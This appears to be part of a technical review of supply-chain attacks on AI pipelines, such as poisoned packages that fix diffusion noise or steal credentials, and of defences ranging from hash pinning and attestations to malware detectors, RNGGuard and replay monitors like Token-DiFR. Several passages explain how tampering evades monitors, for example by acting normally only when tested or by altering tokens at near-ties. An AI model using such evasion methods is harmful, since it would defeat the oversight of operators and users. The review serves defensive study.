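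### What DiffusionHijack's claim covers

You et al. call their attack inherently undetectable because the weights don't change, neither the prompt nor the output looks abnormal, and the tampering happens below the model. They compare it with four other kinds of attack but consider only two defences: weight audits and filters on inputs and outputs.

The paper is right that weight audits miss the attack, because the change isn't in the weights. It is mostly right about filters that judge one picture at a time, but its reasoning is inconsistent. It describes the pictures as "semantically consistent" when arguing that the attack is undetectable, but its results report a "substantial deviation from the user's intended content". If the pictures deviated that much, a filter that compared each picture with its prompt might catch them.

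The comparison leaves out repeated outputs, which expose the fixed noise in as few as two pictures, and checks of the installed code. The attack replaces a PyTorch function in memory, so PyTorch's own files still match the official release, but the package that makes the replacement has to contain the code for it. A reviewer can find that code, and a program can check whether PyTorch's function is still the original one. You and colleagues call for tools that verify the random number generator while the pipeline runs, which assumes that the attack can be detected.

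## Checks before a package is installed

Keeping a tampered package off a machine avoids the need to detect it from its outputs. Several checks can help, but each verifies only a narrow fact, such as whether a file has changed or who uploaded it. The table compares the checks against four ways of delivering a malicious package.

| Check | Misleading name | Right name, wrong index | Upload with a stolen token | Hijacked release process |
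|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | Stops it | No help | No help | No help |
| Lock file with hashes | No help | Stops it, if the file lists the genuine package | Stops it until the next update | Stops it until the next update |
| Waiting period | Helps if someone reports the package in time | Same | Same | Same |
| Provenance attestation | Helps if the user knows the right publisher | Same | Exposes it, if the project normally attests | No help |

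### Names and quarantine

A name check shows whether a package is the one the user meant to install. The user can copy the name from the project's own instructions and look at who publishes the package. A program can compare the name with a list of popular packages and warn about near matches. It can also search the Open Source Security Foundation's public reports of malicious packages, as Douglas encourages developers to do in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*. This search finds only packages that somebody has already reported.

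A package's age and popularity are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. PyPI also lets people take over the names of unmaintained projects, so a familiar name can later belong to a different publisher.

PyPI automatically quarantines a suspicious package, blocking it for everyone, once reports about it carry enough weight. Reports from trusted researchers count for more. Because quarantine depends on these reports, a package stays available at least until someone reports it. According to PyPI, the first report on telnyx came 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, so even an instant response would have left the package available for that long.

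### Lock files with hash pinning

A lock file lists every package a program needs, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and the hash of each file. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and rejects any that doesn't match. PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" command records versions without hashes, so its output is not a lock file.

Hash pinning stops an attacker who alters a file on a mirror, adds a file to an old release, or offers a package of the same name from another index. It also keeps users on the version they already have when an attacker publishes a malicious new one.

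Hash pinning can't show that the recorded file was safe, so it protects a user only if the first copy was clean. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out that a malicious release has valid hashes, which the lock file accepts at the next update. Anyone who updated a LiteLLM lock file during the March attack could have recorded the malware's hash, and the installer would then have accepted only that file.

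### Waiting before adopting a release

Installers can also ignore releases below a certain age. uv, an alternative to pip, has a setting for this, and pip has accepted a cut-off date since version 26.0. In April 2026, PyPI expected pip 26.1 to accept a minimum age, such as three days.

Waiting three days to install new versions would have protected users from the malicious PyPI releases of LiteLLM, telnyx and Agent Framework, all of which were gone within four hours. It would have protected users of PyTorch's nightly builds less well in 2022, because the fake torchtriton package stayed up for about five days. People who waited three days could still have installed it on the last two.

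Waiting also delays security fixes, which is becoming riskier because attackers with AI tools can turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours, according to Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

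Waiting before installing a new release also relies on someone finding the malware in the meantime. If everyone had waited to install LiteLLM's March release, no crashes would have alerted users, and the researchers who scan new releases would have had to find the malware. A package that only changed pictures might go undetected for longer than any reasonable wait, since users and scanners would have little to report.

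### Trusted publishing and attestations

A project that uses Trusted Publishing tells PyPI which automated build process may upload its releases. PyPI gives that process a short-lived token for each upload, so the project doesn't need a long-lived token that somebody could steal.

The process can also attach a provenance attestation, a signed statement that links a file's hash to the process that published it. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes how the signing works:

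1. The service that runs the build, such as GitHub, gives the process an identity token.
2. The process creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key, with the token, to the signing service Sigstore.
3. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to the process's identity.
4. The process signs the statement with the private key, which it can then discard.

Public logs record the certificate and the signature, and PyPI treats an attestation as verified only if it includes proof of both entries. Most projects already using Trusted Publishing did not have to change anything to get attestations (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024).

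Attestations can expose an upload that bypassed the build process. On 19 May 2026, an attacker with Microsoft's publishing credentials uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask within 35 minutes. Kurmi (2026) found no matching build in Microsoft's repository for any of them. The standard lock-file format pylock.toml can store attestations, and snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that they would have revealed a similar direct upload to people using the format.

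Someone still has to notice that an attestation is missing. PyPI (2026) made this easier in November by adding a security tab to each project's page. The tab warns when provenance is incomplete or inconsistent, or when it has changed or disappeared since earlier releases.

A valid attestation proves only that whoever signed the file had access to a particular identity during the build, so a malicious package can have one. An attacker can create a repository, publish a typosquatted package from it and attach a genuine attestation. An attacker who controls a real project's build process can do the same under the project's own name. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the March attack, but in October the attackers had its release process build and sign the malware, which would therefore have passed a check of which project's process had published it.

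Woodruff writes in *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing* that Trusted Publishing is just a form of authentication, and that PyPI deliberately shows no green tick for it. PyPI's *Security model* advises projects to guard access to a Trusted Publisher as they would an upload token. Less common kinds of attestation can cover tampering before the build, but they require specialised build systems.

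Attestations also help after an attack. The ultralytics project was using them when attackers hijacked it, and Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, says they helped investigators audit what the attackers did.

### Signatures on model files

A developer can sign a model's files too, so that users can confirm who released them and that nobody has altered them since. This protects against someone swapping the weights on a mirror, but not against a poisoned pipeline package, which runs with genuine weights.

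If the signature covers only the weights, an attacker can still change the Python code or settings in the same repository without invalidating it. A signature on a whole GGUF file also covers the chat template, but it would be equally valid if a volunteer had altered the template before signing, so the user has to know whose signature to expect.

### Reading the code

A person who reads the code can in principle catch any of these attacks, including one that a genuine publisher has signed, but reading it takes a long time. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) marked the malicious lines in 370 Python packages and estimated that this takes 75 to 120 minutes per package. Only 7.1% of the 90,527 lines were malicious, and each suspicious feature took up about two lines on average.

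One person reviewing the 305 dependencies of Hugging Face's transformers library at 75 minutes each would need about 380 hours. This rough estimate may be too high, because marking every malicious line takes longer than deciding whether a package is safe, or too low, because popular libraries are much larger than most malware.

A reviewer has to read the files that pip will install, because the source repository may be clean even if the package has been tampered with. The review takes skill as well as time. Most participants in the GradLock study missed the malicious training code.

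### How automatic detectors work

Nobody can read every new release, so researchers have built programs that pick out suspicious ones. The simplest, such as GuardDog, flag code that matches a fixed list of suspicious patterns. These patterns are often a poor guide to what the code is for. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a harmless image-processing package with one that steals data. Both encode data and contact a web address, and GuardDog and two similar tools flagged the harmless one.

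Other detectors learn from examples. They turn each package into a list of numbers, called static features because the detector obtains them without running the code. A classifier then learns which combinations are typical of malware. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) counts how often a package uses each of 215 sensitive functions, such as those that read files, open network connections or run commands. It also looks for suspicious sequences, such as collecting information about the machine and then opening a connection, and for text that looks random enough to be disguised code. It scores each package, and the user sets the score that triggers an alert.

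*MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, MalGuard, that also considers how functions are connected. It builds a graph with a node for each function and a link for each call from one function to another, then measures each function's centrality, or how well connected it is. The simplest measure divides a function's number of links by the number of other functions, so a function linked to four of eight others scores 0.5. MalGuard averages each function's score across known malicious packages, takes the 500 highest-scoring functions and has a language model discard those with no malicious use, such as "print". The remaining functions' scores become the features. A package that uses a sensitive function only incidentally is then less likely to trigger an alert.

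CHASE, the detector by Toda and Mori, uses language-model agents. A supervisor agent reads the code, plans the investigation and gives tasks to two others. One decodes hidden text and can run suspicious fragments in isolation, while the other downloads files from web addresses in the code and looks up their reputations. In one case, the agents decoded a hidden command, found a Dropbox link in it and looked up the address, which seven security vendors had flagged. The supervisor then wrote a report explaining its verdict. CHASE took about four and a half minutes to check a typical package.

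### Why most alerts can be wrong

Recall is the share of malicious packages that a detector finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages that it flags. Because malicious releases are rare, most alerts can be wrong even when recall is very high and the false-positive rate is very low.

As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 10,000 releases are malicious, and that a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

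- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alerts that are right: 9.5 ÷ 109.4 ≈ 8.7%

The detector raises about 109 alerts, and fewer than one in ten is correct. The published tests show the same effect. The false-positive rates for MalGuard and the last column for Montaruli and colleagues' laboratory test are derived from the other published figures.

| Detector and test | Share of packages that were malicious | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts that were right |
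|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGuard, its developers' test | 49% | 98.4% | About 0.4% | 99.6% |
| MalGuard, retested by Toda and Mori | 17% | 92.2% | About 0.5% | 97.2% |
| CHASE | 17% | 98.4% | 0.08% | 99.6% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, laboratory | 49% | 95.6% | 1% | About 99% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, live PyPI, looser setting | 0.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 18.7% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, live PyPI, stricter setting | 0.2% | 42.6% | 0.09% | 53.2% |

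The live test covered 91,949 releases over 37 days in spring 2025. Of these releases, 216 were malicious, about one in 426. The detector found 180 of them and raised 781 false alarms with the looser setting, and found 92 and raised 81 false alarms with the stricter one.

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to check packages for malware. The registry introduced its own malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues argue that the stricter setting of their detector fits the time available, since reviewing its false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week at a minute each. But the maintainers would also have to review the correct alerts, which brings the total to about 33 minutes, and the detector would still miss more than half of the malware.

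A company can accept a much higher false-positive rate because it uses far fewer packages than PyPI hosts. At one multinational, the detector checked 1,596 releases of the company's dependencies over the same 37 days. Even with a setting that flagged 10% of harmless releases on PyPI, it raised only 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. None of the packages was attacked in that period, so the trial didn't measure how many attacks the detector would catch.

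If CHASE's measured false-positive rate is accurate, it is low enough for the tool to be useful on PyPI. If one release in 426 is malicious, about three-quarters of CHASE's alerts would be correct. However, the measured rate is based on only two false alarms among 2,475 harmless packages. The true rate could plausibly be 0.3%, in which case fewer than half of the alerts would be correct. Running analyses in parallel makes speed less of an obstacle. Toda and Mori ran ten at once on a single graphics processor, which would just about keep up with the 2,500 or so releases a day in the live test.

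MalGuard has also been useful on live data. In about five weeks, it flagged 144 of 64,348 newly uploaded packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the others were harmless test projects. The reviewers examined only the flagged packages, so nobody knows how many malicious ones MalGuard missed.

### New malware, disguises and large packages

Detectors become outdated as attackers change their methods. The MalGuard team trained four ordinary classifiers on packages from 2021 and 2022. The classifiers detected 80 to 82% of malicious packages from those years, but only 51 to 57% of those from 2024.

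Disguising malicious code can also help it evade detection. When Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote malicious packages to hide familiar patterns, their detector's recall fell from 95% to 24%. Training it on such packages raised recall to 87%, but only for the kinds of disguise used in training. Attackers do not yet seem to need much disguise. In an earlier live test, only 26% of the malicious packages detected used any of these techniques.

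Most of these tests also use small packages that were malicious from the start, whereas a hijacked release has a few malicious lines hidden in a large, genuine library. The MalGuard paper partly imitated this by adding up to five files from harmless packages to each malicious one and retraining the classifiers. The lowest F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are right, was still 91.1%. This is encouraging, but LiteLLM is much larger than five files, so the classifiers might still miss malicious code in a library of that size.

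CHASE avoids reading large packages in full by examining only the setup script, the package's initialisation file and the files it imports. An earlier study found that 87.6% of malicious packages run their code during installation or import. But of the 92 malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught with its stricter setting, 41% kept the malicious code outside the setup script and initialisation file. CHASE would read only the part of that code that is in the imported files.

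A language model without CHASE's tools is less reliable. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 10 malicious and 93 harmless files. Most models caught nearly all the malware, but in 51% of the combinations of model and settings, more than half of the alerts were wrong. Changing only how randomly one model chose its words raised its score from zero to perfect. GPT-4.1 was almost perfect throughout. With only ten malicious files, small differences between models mean little, and all 13 are well behind the best models of late 2026.

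### Would a detector notice a changed seed?

A package that fixes an image model's random seed, or adds a gloomy direction to its embeddings, doesn't have to read passwords, run commands or contact a server, but detectors learn mainly from packages that do. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues sorted the malicious features in their 370 packages into 47 types, none of which concerns random numbers, embeddings or a model's outputs. None of the 215 functions that Montaruli and colleagues count comes from PyTorch. MalGuard selects its functions from known malware, so a function that no known malware uses cannot become a feature.

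Loading the attacker's stored data would hardly distinguish a poisoned package from other AI packages, which open files of numbers all the time. A detector might still pick up the loading, because a package that reads the mood direction from disk, for example, has to open a file, which is one of the 215 functions.

A language model could in principle work out what the code does to the pictures, but it would still have to decide whether the publisher meant harm, and models are poor at this. In tests by Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, models missed 88% of cases in which a package used innocent-looking features as a decoy. The researchers explain that when code runs as documented, a model can't distinguish a genuine feature from an attack. Setting a seed is a documented feature of nearly every image pipeline. The language models that audited the secret-stealing fine-tuning code also missed its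 purpose.

All of this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies tested a detector on a package that changed only a seed or an embedding. It suggests that detectors based on static features would usually miss such a package, but agents are harder to predict. CHASE's two false alarms came from treating insecure code as malicious, so an agent might also flag a package for replacing another library's functions, even if it didn't detect the effect on the pictures. A simple rule could flag such replacements too, but it would also flag legitimate testing and acceleration tools, and nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

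## Protections while the pipeline runs

If a tampered package gets past the checks before installation, a defender can still try to limit or expose it when it runs. Some proposed protections run inside the same program as the poisoned code, so the code can interfere with them. Others run in a separate program or on another machine.

### Noise from a quantum generator

DiffusionHijack works because the attacker knows the latent noise before the pipeline uses it. You and colleagues propose taking the noise from a quantum random number generator, a device that measures a physical process whose outcome nobody can predict. Theirs is a card that plugs into a server. The defence has four steps:

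1. The card produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. The program converts each one to a normally distributed number with Φ⁻¹, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes about 1.96.
3. It arranges 16,384 of these numbers in the shape of the latents for a 512-pixel picture.
4. It passes them to the pipeline through the latents argument, the setting for ready-made noise, so the pipeline does not call PyTorch's random function for its starting noise.

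With the defence in place, similarity fell from 1.00 to about the level of unmodified runs. The average SSIM was 0.183 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.179 for unmodified runs) and 0.402 on XL (0.400 for unmodified runs). Preparing the noise takes less than a millisecond per picture, and the stored numbers occupy about 400 MB of memory. The researchers call this overhead negligible but acknowledge that the hardware is an extra expense and won't suit every user.

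In the experiments, the card had produced 50 million numbers in advance, enough for about 3,050 pictures of this size, and the program loaded them from storage. Storing the numbers weakens the defence, because a poisoned package with the user's permissions could read the file and obtain the noise before the pipeline used it.

The latents argument also supplies only the starting noise. When η is above 0, the pipeline draws more noise at every step from the function the attacker replaced. Similarity still fell to the normal level at η = 0.2 and 0.5 because each picture started from different noise, but the attacker kept control of the later draws.

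### What the theorem proves

You et al. prove that the quantum noise has zero probability of equalling a block the attacker prepared, however much computing power the attacker has. The proof treats each noise value as a point on a continuous line, where any single point has probability zero. The attacker's block is a single point in a space with 16,384 dimensions, so it also has probability zero. The quantum source matters only because its output is independent of everything the attacker knows.

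Computers can store only a limited set of values, so the real probability is slightly above zero. The researchers' upper limit of 1 in 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ is too low because it assumes that every 64-bit pattern is equally likely, which is not true of a normal distribution. If a pipeline rounds its noise to 16 bits, for example, the most common value comes up about once in 4,200 draws. An attacker who filled the whole block with that value would match the real noise about once in 2¹⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰ attempts, which is still too rare to matter in practice.

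A more serious problem is that the theorem covers the noise that the program passes to the pipeline, but the pipeline may not use it. The program passes the noise as the latents argument to an ordinary Python function. If the poisoned package supplies or replaces that function, it can discard the quantum noise and use the attacker's block. The user would then get the attacker's picture even though the theorem still holds. The threat model of You and colleagues includes a poisoned copy of the pipeline library, which could do this. Their experiments support the defence only against code that replaces PyTorch's random function and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

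They also suggest cheaper sources, such as the operating system's random numbers, which draw on unpredictable events like the timing of hardware signals. They rank these below quantum hardware because attackers can sometimes recover a system generator's internal state, and because users of processors' built-in random-number instructions have to trust the manufacturer, though buyers of a quantum card have to trust its manufacturer too. The difference hardly matters for this attack, because the attacker must know the noise in advance and either source normally prevents that. One picture needs about 131 kilobytes of random data, which an ordinary computer can supply almost instantly.

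A poisoned pipeline can discard the noise from these cheaper sources too, so the researchers go too far in calling them immune to DiffusionHijack. Prabhu and colleagues point out that an attacker can also tamper with the program's call to the operating system's random source.

### RNGGuard

RNGGuard, a tool by Prabhu and colleagues, protects the random functions themselves. Before the program runs, RNGGuard uses CodeQL to search a library's source code. For PyTorch, it starts from seven basic random functions and finds all the others that depend on them. The search produces a list of functions to protect and the distribution each should follow.

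While the program runs, RNGGuard replaces the basic functions in memory with its own versions, the same technique that DiffusionHijack uses. It has two run-time modes. In static mode, its functions use a generator seeded by the operating system unless the caller supplies another generator. For differentially private training, they use a cryptographic generator. In dynamic mode, RNGGuard tests whether each batch of 100 numbers follows the right distribution.

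In ordinary training, one pass through a set of training pictures took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. With differentially private training, static mode added 16.5% to the time for a pass. For dynamic mode, the paper reports an overhead of 650%, but its separate timings rise from 55 seconds to 571, an increase of more than 900%. Running the tests alongside the training and checking only every tenth sequence reduced the time to 108 seconds.

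Image generation would slow down less, because a pipeline may draw noise only once per picture. Dynamic mode's measured speed is about 1.6 milliseconds per thousand numbers, so it would need roughly 26 milliseconds for a 512-pixel picture. False alarms would be a bigger problem, because RNGGuard warns the user when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the noise for one picture would require 163 tests. Even perfect noise would therefore trigger one or two warnings per picture.

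RNGGuard detected an attack that gave a model's starting weights the wrong distribution. DiffusionHijack would be harder to catch, because its stored block can pass any test of the distribution. Its seeded version can supply its own generator, and static mode accepts this because honest users also supply one when they want a repeatable picture.

RNGGuard also has to load before the libraries it protects. A .pth file runs before the user's script, and a package imported later can replace RNGGuard's functions. RNGGuard helps against unsafe default settings and attackers who did not expect it, but a prepared attacker can undo its changes.

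### Checking the graph during training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's poisoned training code computes a hidden loss as well as the ordinary one, and each extra loss requires another pass through the model. The researchers propose looking for those passes in the computational graph, a record of the operations that produced the loss and how they connect. An expert builds the graph with clean code, checks it and signs it. The training program then compares its own graph with the signed one at every step, because a backdoor can succeed even if the code trains it in only some steps. The graph's structure is easier to check than the loss, which varies with the hardware and the random numbers.

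The defence assumes that the attacker controls only the code that computes the loss and cannot alter the trusted graph. But a poisoned package in the same program can also replace the comparison with a function that always reports a match, or submit a clean graph for checking and train the model with a different one. The signature protects the stored graph but not the program that reads it. Moving the comparison to a separate program would not be enough, because that program would still get the current graph from the training program.

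Other attacks on training might not change the graph. Rahaman and colleagues' malicious runtime extension can alter weights directly, outside the loss computation. In Li and colleagues' secret-stealing attack, the attacker writes the model's code, so a graph built from that code could include the malicious steps unless the expert recognised them.

### Isolating the pipeline

A defender can instead assume that the package is hostile and restrict what it can reach. The pipeline can run in a container or virtual machine that has the weights but no personal files, credentials or network connection. A small program outside it sends in the prompt and collects the picture. The credential stealers in the hijacked LiteLLM and Agent Framework releases would have found little to steal there and could not have sent anything to a server.

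A model that runs on the user's own machine is easiest to isolate. A gateway such as LiteLLM has to call other companies' models, so it needs a network connection. An operator can still limit the gateway to approved addresses and have a separate program add the API keys to outgoing requests.

The pipeline must also return its output, and poisoned code can hide data there. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studies a compromised server that encodes data in a language model's choice of tokens. It concludes that an operator can monitor and slow this channel but cannot close it. In one test, an attack that leaked about 0.03 bits per token escaped detection for 250 replies. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 replies of the study's average length. The attacker also has to collect the replies,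 which is easy with a public chatbot and much harder if the user keeps the outputs private.

Isolation does not stop a package from changing pictures. A filter in a separate process can block some of the changed pictures, but it needs its own clean installation. If it uses the same Python environment as the pipeline, a poisoned .pth file will run inside the filter too.

### Comparing with a trusted copy

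Some altered pictures would pass any filter. A tester can find them by generating the same picture with a trusted copy of the pipeline and comparing the two. Supplying the noise from outside the pipeline lets both machines start from identical numbers.

1. The tester installs the trusted copy on a separate machine, using packages that somebody has reviewed and weights that match the developer's.
2. A program outside both pipelines draws the noise and records it with the prompt, the picture size, the number of steps and the guidance scale.
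3. Both pipelines receive these inputs. If η is above 0, they also need the same noise for every later step.
4. The outside program compares the two pictures.

If the suspect pipeline runs Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and discards the supplied noise, the two pictures start from different noise and their SSIM averages about 0.40. Two untampered pipelines given the same noise should score close to 1, so one comparison will usually reveal the problem.

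Honest pictures can differ slightly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. The order can change with the type of graphics card and with the batch size, which is the number of pictures the card processes together. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, measured how large these differences are. The table gives the average SSIM between honest pictures from the same model at 16-bit precision.

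| Model | Same setup, run again | Different type of card | Alone and in a batch of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.875 |
| HiDream-O1 | 1.000 | 0.913 | 1.000 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.999 |

None of the 302 SDXL pairs from different cards matched exactly, so a test that required identical files would raise a false alarm every time. A similarity threshold of 0.9 would accept a typical honest pair and still catch replaced noise. It might also catch the mood attack by Huang and colleagues, whose pictures averaged 0.70 against the originals on Stable Diffusion 2.1. But the threshold would not work for FLUX 3 Klein, because honest pictures from two types of card differed about as much as the attack's pictures did from the originals.

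The number format also affects the scores. The SDXL figures in the table are for fp16, a common 16-bit format. In bf16, a coarser 16-bit format, pairs of pictures, one made alone and one in a batch, averaged only 0.876, and the worst pair scored 0.464.

The best solution is to run both pipelines with the same type of graphics card, library versions, number format and batch size, and require them to produce identical images. Even a small alteration would then be detectable. Conde and colleagues repeated runs on one setup, so a tester should first confirm that two separate machines of the same type also produce identical images.

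### Triggers that the comparison misses

Poisoned code may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use. If only testers supply their own noise, the code can run correctly whenever someone supplies noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with language models. Replies are easiest to check at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, so a dishonest provider could behave well at that setting and cheat at all others.

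The tester can avoid this by supplying the noise for every request and choosing which pictures to check at random, after the pipeline has returned them. If the code alters a share *f* of the pictures and the tester checks a share *c*, the chance of missing every alteration in *n* pictures is

(1 − f · c)ⁿ

If the code alters one picture in 1,000 and the tester checks 5% of all pictures, the chance of missing every alteration is about 61% after 10,000 pictures and 0.7% after 100,000. A busy service would eventually find the tampering. A home user, who makes far fewer pictures, could check every one, but the trusted copy would then be making every picture too, so the user could keep those and uninstall the suspect package.

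The comparison misses theft that leaves the output unchanged. It also misses any tampering present in both copies, such as the same poisoned dependency or an altered chat template in the same model file.

The method is also harder to apply to training. Conde and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a very different trained model. Two untampered training runs on different machines could therefore produce very different weights, so a tester could not tell from such a difference whether a run had been poisoned.

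### Replaying a language model's replies

Karvonen and colleagues' method for text, Token-DiFR, requires the provider and the tester to agree on a seed. For each token, the sampling code adds random noise from that seed to every candidate's score and picks the highest total. The tester later puts the whole reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than writing the reply again, and calculates

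gap = highest total − total of the token in the reply

If the trusted copy computes a total of 5.0 for "yes" and 4.9 for "no", a reply of "no" has a gap of 0.1, which rounding could explain. A reply using a token with a total of 1.0 has a gap of 4.0 and is much more suspicious.

More than 98% of tokens matched between honest machines. On two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed, so the method should expose a package that secretly replaces the seed. The researchers also simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens, choosing each one at random from the 2 or 32 most likely candidates. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the gaps failed to detect the two-candidate version when the comparison had to allow for several types of honest machine, but giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this.

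Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found differences in 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens when they replayed honest replies. Between 41% and 87% of replies contained at least one difference, so an alarm at the first mismatch would be useless. Their monitor instead accumulates evidence, starting at 1 and updating it after each reply:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ · (A − q))

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets how strongly each reply counts. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious reply multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. Six suspicious replies in a row would push the evidence past the alarm threshold of 200. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different minimum gap.

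The chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitoring lasts, provided the prompts and software resemble those used to set up the monitor. The monitor took a median of 6 to 14 replies to catch attackers who did not know the seed. But a poisoned package can often read the seed and then change tokens only where two candidates are nearly tied. Some of the slower attacks of this kind escaped detection.

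*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes running such checks on a separate server with its own hardware and software. A provider could in principle send a mathematical proof of correct computation instead, but producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of LLaMA-2's size. Replaying a reply takes far less computation, but the tester needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model cannot do it themselves.

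### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the operating system cannot read or alter. Someone who uses a pipeline on another company's server can't inspect the machine directly, but can use hardware attestation to check what software was loaded into this area. The processor hashes the software that loads at launch and signs the hash, and the user compares it with the hash of an approved version. The protected area can include an NVIDIA Blackwell graphics card, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

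The protection depends on what the hash covers. The graphics card's own report proves that it is a genuine NVIDIA card in its protected mode, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains for an earlier generation. The report does not identify any Python packages. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a more complete system, whose attestation covers the virtual machine, the container images and the startup commands. A loader then compares the weights, tokenizer and settings with fixed hashes before the model starts.

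A poisoned package inside the approved image would pass all these checks, because its hash is the expected one. Replacing a function after launch does not change the launch measurement. If an approved startup command downloads the newest packages from PyPI, the command's hash stays the same even when those packages change. Hardware attestation is therefore roughly equivalent to hash pinning for a remote machine. It can confirm that the machine started the software somebody reviewed, but somebody still has to do the review. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as trustworthy as the protected environment, the list of approved software and the hardware maker's signing system.

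Speed is no longer a major obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Several smaller providers, such as Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud, already sell such services. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer them through their model interfaces, although Google and Amazon rent out protected machines that can run customers' own software.

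### Defences by type of attack

The table assumes that the poisoned package is already running.

| Defence | Theft | Noise control | Prompt-path changes | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum or operating-system noise | No help | Stops code that replaces only PyTorch's random function | No help | No help |
| RNGGuard | No help | Helps if the attacker has not prepared for it | No help | Helps against some attacks on random numbers |
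| Trusted computational graph | No help | No help | No help | Detects extra losses if the attacker controls only the loss code |
| Isolation | Stops direct theft, but small secrets can leak through outputs | No help | No help | Stops code from sending data out, but not from storing it in the weights |
| Filter in a separate process | May block recognisable secrets in outputs | Blocks forbidden pictures | Blocks forbidden outputs | May block some harmful outputs of the finished model |
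| Trusted copy | No help unless the theft changes the output | Detects it in the outputs checked | Detects changes larger than the honest variation | Little help, because honest training runs can differ widely |
| Attested hardware | Exposes unapproved software at launch | Same | Same | Same, if the training machine uses it |
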